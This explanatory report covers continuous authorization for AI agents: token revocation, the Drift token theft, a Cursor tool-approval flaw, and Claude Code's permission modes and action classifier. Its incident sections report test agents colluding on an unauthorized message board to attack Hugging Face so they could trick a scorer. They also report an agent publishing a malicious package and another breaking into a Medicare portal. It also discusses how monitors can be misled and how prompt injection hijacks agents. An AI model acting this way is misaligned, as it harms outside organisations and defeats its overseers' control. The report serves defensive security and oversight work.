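Each message identifies the sender, the intended receiver and the subject, and can say when the event happened as well as when the message was sent. A receiver can use the two times to work out how old the news is. In one of the profile's sample messages, the times are 168 seconds apart.

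CAEP lets the receiver decide how to respond. The receiver "can attenuate access", for example by ending the session, requiring a new login or letting the user read but not edit. Compatibility is also limited. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for products that exchange these messages, but its use cases cover only session revocation, credential changes and device compliance. A product need not support all three.

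None of the eight event types specifically covers a change in the model behind an agent. A vendor could report it as a change in risk level, because that event type accepts subjects other than people and devices and lets the sender give a reason. The vendor and the workshop's services would have to agree on what the message meant.

Microsoft bases Continuous Access Evaluation on CAEP. If an administrator revokes an employee's access while the employee is reading email, Entra ID sends a revocation event to Exchange, the email service. When the employee's program next presents its token, Exchange rejects the token even though it has not expired and sends the program back to Entra ID, which asks the employee to log in again. Entra ID also sends an event when an administrator disables or deletes an account, when a password changes, when someone turns on multifactor authentication for the user,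 or when its risk software rates the user high-risk.

According to Microsoft's documentation, a token ordinarily lasts one hour, but it can last up to 28 hours in programs that support these signals. Revocation should take effect almost immediately but can take up to 15 minutes. Services enforce rules about network addresses at once, whereas changes to access policies and group membership can take up to a day to take effect. An administrator who wants to narrow someone's access immediately should therefore revoke the session as well as remove the person from the group.

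ERNW's measurements mostly fit these figures. Insinuator reports that revocation usually took 10 to 40 seconds at SharePoint and Teams and up to five minutes at Exchange, though the testers took only three measurements for each combination of service and event. Coverage was the larger problem, since 33 of the 740 Microsoft resources that the testers could check (about 4.5%) supported the signals.

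### Whether revocation beats a short lifetime

With revocation, a thief can use a token for the time it takes someone to detect the theft plus the time it takes the signal to arrive. Call this total T. The token may also expire first. If T is shorter than the lifetime L, this happens with probability T/L, and the thief then has T/2 on average. Otherwise the thief has the full T. The average exposure is therefore

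(T/L) × (T/2) + (1 − T/L) × T = T − T²/(2L)

Suppose someone notices the theft after two hours and the signal takes 15 minutes to arrive. A thief can then use a stolen 28-hour token for about 2 hours 10 minutes on average, which is far less than the 14 hours without revocation but more than the 30 minutes with an ordinary one-hour token and no signals. The 28-hour token gives the thief less time than the one-hour token only if detection and delivery together take less than about half an hour.

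Microsoft states that the longer lifetime makes applications more stable "without affecting security posture". This seems too optimistic, because the claim depends on quick detection and the use of a stolen token often looks ordinary. Insinuator recommends setting an explicit sign-in frequency, which returns the lifetime to 60 to 90 minutes while the revocation signals keep working. Only 7 of the 33 supported resources issued the longer-lived tokens in ERNW's tests.

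These calculations assume that the thief has stolen only an access token, which a program presents to a service. Programs usually also hold a refresh token, which they exchange for new access tokens so that the user doesn't have to log in every hour. *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation unfold* (Mohammad, 2024) gives the refresh token's lifetime as up to 14 days or more. A thief who steals the refresh token can get a new access token whenever the old one expires, so shortening the access token's lifetime gives little protection. An agent that works while its owner is away needs a stored credential, and thieves target stores of credentials, as the 2025 theft of tokens from the sales-chat product Drift showed.

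Revoking the refresh token prevents new access tokens from being issued, but the last one may still work for up to 90 minutes. Microsoft's signals were meant to eliminate this delay, but the program requesting a token chooses whether to ask for one that responds to them. Insinuator notes that a thief can therefore ask for one that does not.

A better defence is to tie the refresh token to one device, so that a copy won't work on any other. Microsoft calls this token protection, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) presents it as a complement to revocation signals. Token protection doesn't help against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still uses its own token.

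### When the requester is an agent

A conventional ordering program makes the same few kinds of request every day, so an administrator can list them and forbid everything else. An agent chooses its actions as it goes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) adds that an agent can delegate work and change its model or surroundings while earlier authorisations are still in force. The workshop's owner can't know on day 1 which supplier pages, messages and files the agent will need on day 47. If the owner gives it wide access to avoid constant refusals, the policy engine will approve almost anything, however often it runs.

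Delegation can bring back the problem of shared keys, for instance if the purchasing agent passes its token to a helper that compares timber prices. Giving the helper its own identity solves that, but someone must first register the helper and decide which part of the purchasing agent's authority it should have. Researchers have proposed ways to extend zero-trust checks to chains of agents.

Agents also make behavioural checks harder. Valenzuela, in *The Agent Identity Problem*, notes that people keep schedules and have physical limits, while a conventional service account usually has one function, one timing pattern and a small set of calls. Agents fit neither description. The workshop's agent might open 5 ledger entries on Monday and 300 on Tuesday because a timber merchant has gone bankrupt and the workshop needs a new supplier. Valenzuela still recommends building a baseline of each agent's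 volume, timing and destinations. That is reasonable for an agent that only buys timber and fittings, but a general assistant's baseline may be too broad to catch much.

Software can also do more than a person during a short delay. At one request per second, a hijacked agent can make 900 requests before a revocation that takes 15 minutes. Some of Microsoft's protections are more limited for software than for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's general programming interface. The program's developer must opt in, and only three events trigger revocation: disabling the identity, deleting it or rating it as high-risk. The feature does not cover managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft's cloud manages for the customer.

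### Enrolment and purpose

Zero trust still depends on work done at the start. Rose and colleagues warn that the policy engine cannot judge a request without the information to identify the requester and the resource, and they advise organisations to establish strong enrolment before moving to zero trust. Mistakes made during enrolment persist. If the owner accidentally registers the purchasing agent with permission to edit suppliers' bank details, the engine will confirm that permission at every request for 90 days. Enrolment also requires organisations to know which agents they have, and Valenzuela cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which only 21% kept a real-time inventory of them.

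The policy engine judges whether a request is permitted, but a permitted request may not serve the principal's purpose. In 2020, before today's agents existed, Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker who could interact with a software agent might trick it into a task that the attacker had no right to perform. Valenzuela describes a modern version, in which an agent summarises a contract containing hidden instructions to collect passwords and tokens and post them to an outside address. Every identity check passes, and the user receives an ordinary summary.

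Valenzuela proposes putting an enforcement point between the agent and its tools to compare each action with a scope written before deployment. An agent that summarizes documents has no reason to post anything to an unknown address, so the enforcement point would block the attempt. Valenzuela also suggests planting fake credentials that no legitimate task requires, so that using one reveals that an agent is acting outside its task.

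Both measures work when the harmful action is a different kind of action from the permitted ones. Neither would stop a $480 order to a familiar merchant for timber the workshop doesn't need. To refuse that order, the policy engine would need information about what the workshop was building, which none of its five inputs provides.

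## Three failures after approval: stolen tokens, an altered tool and agents that exceeded their tasks

A sound approval can become wrong a few weeks later if someone steals the credential, the approved tool changes, or the agent does something nobody approved. All three happened or came to light in 2025 and 2026, and the companies involved have published enough dates to work out how long most of the problems went unnoticed.

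### Drift's stolen tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use to find and talk to potential buyers. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, a service that stores customer records, by letting Drift hold an OAuth token. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program access an account on another service without being given the password.

These approvals were sound when the companies gave them. In August 2025 a thief was also using the tokens, and Salesforce accepted them because they were genuine. Google's account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), says the thief copied data from about 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesloft, the company behind Drift, first issued an alert on 19 August, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. The next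 day Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and the attacks stopped.

Google told CyberScoop that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Neither company said how many organisations had lost data.

A Google analyst told CyberScoop that the thieves could use a single token stolen from Salesloft to access the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Hundreds of separate approvals therefore depended on how well one company protected the tokens it stored. A customer that reviewed its connection again on 1 August would have found the same product, maker and permissions as before.

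Salesforce's logs recorded the theft as it happened, and they survived even though the thieves deleted their query jobs. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to search the logs for 20 network addresses, 18 of which were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A sales chat agent has no obvious reason to connect through Tor. If Salesforce or its customers had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's servers, they would probably have blocked most of the theft from the first day. Such a rule is easier to apply to a program than to an employee who travels. It would have to list Drift's servers individually, because another of the 20 addresses belonged to Amazon's cloud, which also hosts much ordinary business software. It would not stop a thief working from inside Drift's systems.

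The thieves' bulk export of records was another clue, since it presumably looked different from a chat agent's normal use. An alert on unusual exports could have reached a customer within hours, although it would need a record of normal use for comparison, as a bank's monitoring rules do.

Shorter-lived access tokens would probably have helped little, since Salesloft had to revoke refresh tokens as well.

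Revocation also came too late to contain all the damage. The thieves searched the copied records for other credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud. Cancelling Drift's tokens did not disable those credentials, which stayed valid until their owners changed them. Google's incident responders had seen no further use of those credentials by 26 August, but customers still had to find and replace every secret stored in their customer records.

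Salesloft at first indicated that the theft had not affected customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. But on 28 August Google confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection, and that on 9 August someone had used them to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked these tokens and told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. After a theft from a shared store, it is safer to revoke every token in it at once and restore the connections one by one, even though this interrupts service for customers whose tokens were not stolen.

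The furniture workshop would face the same risk if its agent's vendor stored the mailbox token with those of a thousand other customers. On day 1 the owner can ask whether the mailbox provider will accept that token from any address or only from the vendor's servers. After that, the owner is unlikely to notice a theft at the vendor, so the mailbox provider has to do the checking.

### Cursor's one-time question

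Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI model, and programmers can add tools to it through MCP. A configuration file in the project lists each tool's name, the command that starts it and any settings for that command. Programmers on a project usually share its files, so one person's edit reaches everyone.

Cursor prompted the user to approve each new tool in this file. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, report for the security firm Check Point that Cursor linked the user's answer only to the tool's name. Anyone who could edit the shared file could later put a different command under the same name, and Cursor would run it on a colleague's computer without prompting again.

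Cursor read the configuration every time someone opened the project, but it checked only whether the user had approved a tool of that name. It did not check whether the command was still the one the user had approved.

Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, Cursor released a fix on 29 July, and Check Point published its findings on 5 August. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. The researchers found it by testing what happened when an approved configuration changed. Neither account describes an attack on a real victim, so the case is evidence of a design flaw but not of how often attackers exploit it.

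### Asking again after every change

In the corrected version, any change to a tool's configuration triggers a new request for approval. Charikov and colleagues found that even adding a space triggers one. Cursor's release notes did not specifically mention the flaw, so the researchers ran their own test to confirm the fix.

A program can detect such changes with a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. The editor stores the hash when the user approves the file and computes it again before each use. If anyone has changed even one character, the two hashes will almost certainly differ. The comparison takes a fraction of a second, and the editor notifies the user only if the file has changed. If the editor then runs exactly the text it has just hashed, changes made to the file after the check cannot affect that run.

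However, a hash cannot distinguish a harmless edit from a dangerous one. Suppose a team of programmers shares eight tools, and each tool's entry changes once a month. Each programmer will get 96 approval requests a year. If one of the changes is malicious, each programmer has to spot it among 95 harmless ones, after months of approving changes without trouble.

The team could cut the total from 960 approvals to 96 by having one person review each change before it reaches the others. Requests that show the old and new commands side by side would also let the reviewer judge the change. A reviewer who sees only the tool's name is likely to give the same answer as last time.

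Renewed approval also covers only the text of the configuration. Some tools run on another company's server, and their configuration entries may contain little more than a web address. The company can change the program at that address without changing the entry, so the editor doesn't request approval again. An entry that always fetches the newest version of a program has a similar weakness.

If a program runs on the user's machine, the user can approve one version and have the editor compare its hash at each start. The user has no copy of a remote program to hash. The editor could instead save the tool's published description and ask for approval again if it changed, but the program's operator could keep the description and change what the program does with the data it receives. The user then has to rely on the operator's word, perhaps a signed attestation, or monitor the data sent to and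 from the program.

Sending the tool less data also helps. The workshop's catalogue-search tool needs only the name of a hinge and perhaps a quantity. If the agent never gives the tool access to the mailbox, a bad update on day 30 cannot expose the suppliers' invoices.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

AI companies test their models' hacking ability on practice targets in sealed-off computing environments. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic entered real organisations' systems instead. The companies knew which models they were running and had set the tasks themselves, so checking the agents' identity again would not have helped.

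OpenAI's largest incident took place in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises for the evaluator METR. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title, describes about 1,200 agents in separate environments that communicated on an unauthorized message board. The first message appeared on 8 July, and more than 50 agents had posted within a few hours. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

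Hugging Face detected the attack and withdrew access before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its agents on 20 July. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

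OpenAI monitored some of its models during training and testing. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring focused on the uses the company considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Forlini reports that OpenAI also conceded it could have responded faster to some early signals.

The message board was probably the best early signal. One agent saving a file to shared storage is unremarkable, but 50 agents exchanging messages within a few hours is strange when each is supposed to be working alone. A monitor that checks one agent at a time could miss this, but a simple count of contacts between environments would have detected it. This is an inference from the timeline, because the METR investigation excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

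A similar problem arises when a single agent works for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of a long-running model that tests before deployment had missed and that led the company to pause internal access. In one case, the model spent an hour working around a restriction where earlier models had given up. OpenAI argues that approving or blocking individual actions is no longer enough to follow a model's intent over a run that lasts for days. That seems right for persistent attempts at something forbidden, because each failed attempt may look like an ordinary error, and a monitor needs the full record to see that the model is still trying.

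### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and identified three incidents the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed the incidents.

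That review covered only runs in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet. In August Anthropic found that it had left out a set of runs that also had internet access, and that those runs included a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records of model activity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records for Claude to read more closely, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. At ten minutes a record, human reviewers would have needed about 900 working years to read those 9.2 million, so a search this wide is practical only if a model does most of the reading.

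These incidents are a weaker example than the Drift theft of a sound approval that later went wrong. Each model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open from the start. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, knew this. Anthropic says that carefully validating every internet path before the run is one of the measures that could have prevented the incidents. This might not have helped OpenAI, whose agents got out through a previously unknown flaw.

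Checks during the run could also have worked, since each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Even a monitor that read the log an hour late would have had time to stop some runs. But nobody monitored the evaluation logs in real time, and Anthropic had left off the safeguards it ships with its public models because the tests were meant to measure what a model could do without them.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how far the models behave as their developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they pursued the task even when this could cause harm.

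In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed the package before the library's security systems removed it after about an hour. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

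Another model, used only for internal research, behaved better in the original run. It concluded that its target was real and stopped without being told to. But when Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model kept attacking in most of the repeats. The original run, which had looked reassuring in July, gave too favorable an impression of the model.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem, although repeated testing is supposed to prevent this sort of mistake. Too few repetitions cannot be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a later simulation of its incident. At that rate, three independent runs would show the behaviour at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. Anthropic had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within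 its bounds. It has since added such tests. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30% of the simulated runs, an improvement but still a very high rate for an agent with access to anything valuable.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for its own models, which also have more safeguards in public use. But an OpenAI incident in June gives reason for caution, because the agent had only been asked to answer a research question.

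### The Medicare statistics portal

Someone at OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials.

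*OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says OpenAI took 84 days to notify the government, from 18 June to 10 September. That figure is about right, but it probably combines an American date with an Australian one. Information Age places the break-in early on 19 June and OpenAI's email early on 10 September, both in Australian time, which makes the delay 83 days.

For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what had happened. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. OpenAI emailed the agency at least 29 days later. It has said it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

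More monitoring would have shortened only the first part of this delay. To shorten the rest, OpenAI needed a rule about whom to tell and how soon, and a contact at the agency who would read the message immediately. The agency could have started repairs in August with only a two-line warning.

The time before the company running the agents identified the problem varied widely.

| Incident | When the agents had access | When the company identified it | Time in between |
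|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Peak of the attack 11–13 July | 20 July | About a week from the peak |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | The earliest in April | 24 July | At least 85 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | At least six months |

Hugging Face's announcement led OpenAI and then Anthropic to check their records. Without it, the three longer delays would probably have been even longer.

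### Monitors tried on the same incidents

Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents it had missed. It reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch such behaviour. The cybersecurity classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and another set, designed for agents that work with little supervision, would have blocked two of them.

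Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event did less well. They missed the Mythos 5 incident, the worst of the four, because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated and nobody was being harmed. A monitor that relies on an agent's explanation can repeat the agent's mistake. A network log doesn't have this weakness, since it records a connection to an outside address whatever the model wrote. Using both would make sense, because a log shows little about why the agent made the connection.

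These results probably overstate the monitors' performance somewhat, because Anthropic knew what had gone wrong when it tested them, and new incidents may look different. Anthropic's summary also gives no false-positive rate for the live monitors.

### From an alert to a halt

OpenAI extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. In August it described a system in which small detectors check every piece of text a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

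OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its models. *Control Room* describes a central system that connects all the research jobs in which models produce output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, combines containment during research with alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start to use a model.

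Those 35 seconds begin only when a person or program has decided to stop the job. If an alert and its review each took the full 30 minutes allowed in August, an agent would run for just over an hour after the system surfaced the problem, and the halt itself would take up about 1% of that time. In the Mythos 5 incident, 15 systems installed the package within an hour. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September another of OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it. Faster detection and review would therefore save the most time. A program could pause the agent as soon as a serious alert appears and let staff decide afterwards whether to resume. Each false alarm would then waste up to half an hour of work, which is minor compared with a break-in but adds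 up if alarms are frequent.

OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself goes down. This halts research during an outage but keeps agents from running when nobody can stop them. The workshop could similarly have its payment card stop working unless the owner confirmed each week that the orders looked right. A forgotten review would then block purchases instead of letting them continue unseen, and the agent could take at most about 280 actions between confirmations. However, if the owner fell ill for a fortnight and couldn't confirm the orders, the workshop would run short of timber.

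## Coding agents: standing rules, user approvals and automated review of each action

Early Android phones asked for permissions only once, when the user installed an app, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups 17% paid attention to the list, and only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions let an app do. In 2015 Google changed Android so that apps request a permission when they need it and users can revoke it at any time, as Lake (2015) explains in *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions*. Smith and Hogben (2016), in *Marshmallow and User Data*, told developers that the change was mandatory for every app written for Android 6.0. *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission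 dialogs using in-context surveys* found that users still accepted 84% of requests, with refusal rates ranging from 10% for the calendar to 23% for the microphone. Participants often based their decision on whether they expected the app to need the permission, which is easier to judge while using an app than before installing it.

A phone app asks for permission only a few times, whereas a coding agent can ask hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Its users can set rules in advance, approve each action themselves or leave the review to a second model, so one product allows a comparison of all three. Anthropic's documentation lists six permission modes.

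| Mode | What happens to an action that no rule covers |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network requests |
| Accept edits | Edits and common file commands in the project folder go ahead, and Claude Code asks about most other actions |
| Plan | The agent researches and writes a plan, and edits wait until the user approves it |
| Auto | A second model, the classifier, reviews most actions other than reading files and editing the project |
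| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses anything it would otherwise ask about |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything runs without a check |

Manual mode used to be the default in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an automated alternative as a preview on 24 March. Auto mode became the default on several paid plans on 14 August, and recent versions start interactive sessions in it on every plan.

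### Rules written in advance

In any mode, users can add rules that deny particular actions. These rules take little compute and are reliable, because the software compares each command with them without consulting a model or interrupting anyone. A user can also type "don't push" into the conversation, and the classifier will then block attempts to send code to a shared repository. But the classifier finds that instruction by rereading the conversation at each check, and Claude Code condenses older messages in long sessions to save space. This can remove the instruction, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must be guaranteed.

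These rules match the text of a command, a file path or a web address, which limits what they can forbid. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares Claude Code's built-in controls with the security rules that programmers write for it in plain language. The rule "Never commit secrets", for example, has no built-in equivalent, because no permission pattern checks a file's contents. An automated count found equivalents for 16.6% of the written rules, and human labelling suggested that this figure was much too high.

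Users also write rules that allow too much. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which allows nearly anything, including deleting files or sending them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits among OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority of whom let Codex, the company's coding agent, run every command beginning with "python". These people were probably trying to avoid prompts, but their rules stayed in force for every later task. Claude Code's auto mode suspends the broadest such rules while it is on.

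People outside the software industry may have the opposite problem and be unwilling to commit to any rule. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused each action. A second group saw only the actions a model passed on to them, which included all seven that went beyond the task. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, which were spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

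The group that set rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for the group that made every decision itself and 54% for the group that had a model's help. The rule-setting group set 114 of its 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. Its members then approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that made every decision itself. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

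The difference between the rules and the model's help was no longer statistically significant after Yan's correction for multiple comparisons. Assignment was also not fully random, because all late recruits went into the group with rules. A traveller might welcome some of the "excessive" actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Everyone in the rules group who saw the prompt for that call approved it. The 16 "never" rules did block 31 actions without anyone having to pay attention.

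### Approval fatigue

Someone who has to approve harmless commands all day may stop reading them. Anthropic gave this approval fatigue as a main reason for changing the default. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company had reported in March. A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will still approve 99.9% of them.

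An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

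In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases the tester refused one that the classifier allowed. Together, the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a human to review every action would have raised the classifier's catch rate by about half a percentage point. Showing people only the few actions that a classifier flags as doubtful might help more, though the second group in Yan's study approved nearly half of the excessive actions they were shown this way.

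The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous commands at random. If it did not, the drop may instead have occurred because hasty testers reached their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones.

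The 13.6% figure probably understates how well programmers protect their own work, because the testers had nothing to lose if a command wiped the project. A programmer with a live customer database might read commands more carefully. But programmers' true rate would have to be several times higher to match the classifier on commands this obvious.

People review plans more critically. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but not that they found danger 13 times as often, since they may also reject a plan because it is inefficient or misunderstands the task. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language when the user has already stopped to look, whereas a prompt for one command interrupts other work and often makes little sense without the commands around it.

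A plan is a front-loaded check, however, and the agent writes it before it runs into obstacles such as a failed upload or a missing password. Some of the dangerous behaviour that Anthropic describes begins with such an obstacle. In one case, an agent whose login failed partway through a task began searching configuration files for other credentials. Once the user approves the plan, the work continues in auto mode or with manual approval of edits, so another check still has to cover actions the plan did not include.

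Experienced users seem to prefer monitoring the agent to approving each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that they let the agent work alone for longer but interrupt it more often when something looks unusual. This takes less effort than answering every prompt, but it doesn't work when the user is away.

### How auto mode reviews an action

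Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, explains the design, and the current documentation fills in later changes. An action passes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's rules. A matching rule normally settles the matter at once.
2. Reading files and editing the project folder need no further review. The user can inspect and undo edits later through version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code. Files that hold the agent's own settings, among others, do not get this exemption.
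3. Everything else goes to the classifier, whose first stage gives a quick yes or no without written reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage objects, a slower second stage considers the same material and reasons before deciding.
5. If the second stage also objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

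Using two stages saves time because most actions clear the first. In Anthropic's March tests, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of acceptable actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut the rate of wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, as happened with the monitors that accepted Claude Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation. Leaving out the results also protects the classifier from prompt injection, because hostile text usually enters through them. But the classifier then has less information about a command's target. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that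 name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

The classifier also applies permission narrowly. For example, a request to clean up some branches (separate lines of work in a code repository) does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them. The user can lift a block by naming the action and its target, but the approval normally covers only that action. An instruction given on day 1 is therefore still evidence of what the user wanted, but it does not give the agent general permission.

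When the agent passes part of its work to a helper, the classifier checks at three points. It reviews the task before the helper starts, because the helper will treat the main agent's instruction as if it came from the user, and a later check could not distinguish the two. It then reviews each of the helper's actions as it happens. When the helper finishes, the classifier reviews its work again, in case something the helper read has hijacked it. If this last review finds a problem, the classifier only adds a warning to the helper's report, so the main agent still receives the text and could follow instructions hidden in it.

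### What the error rates mean over a long task

Anthropic measured the March false-positive rate on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to catch.

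Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and one in 1,000 is dangerous. At the March rates, the classifier will block 83 of the 100 dangerous actions and miss 17. It will also block about 400 of the 99,900 acceptable ones, so only about one block in six will be correct. These wrong blocks are less disruptive than a bank's false alarms, because a wrongly blocked agent usually tries another way. If all these actions happened in one session, the limit of 20 blocks would bring in the user about 24 times.

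The misses are more worrying. If the agent makes four dangerous attempts and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.83⁴, or about 53%. This figure is uncertain because the miss rate is uncertain.

| Miss rate | Dangerous actions missed out of 100 | Chance that at least one of four gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 9 | 31% |
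| 17% | 17 | 53% |
| 30% | 30 | 76% |

Real attempts will not be independent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it sometimes treated a request such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to overwrite the project's history. If the classifier misreads a conversation once, it may do so again, so misses would cluster in certain sessions. An agent can also reword a blocked command and try again, which gives it more chances to get through. The limit of three blocks in a row restricts this, but if each attempt had an independent 17% chance of success, at least one of three would still succeed about 43% of the time.

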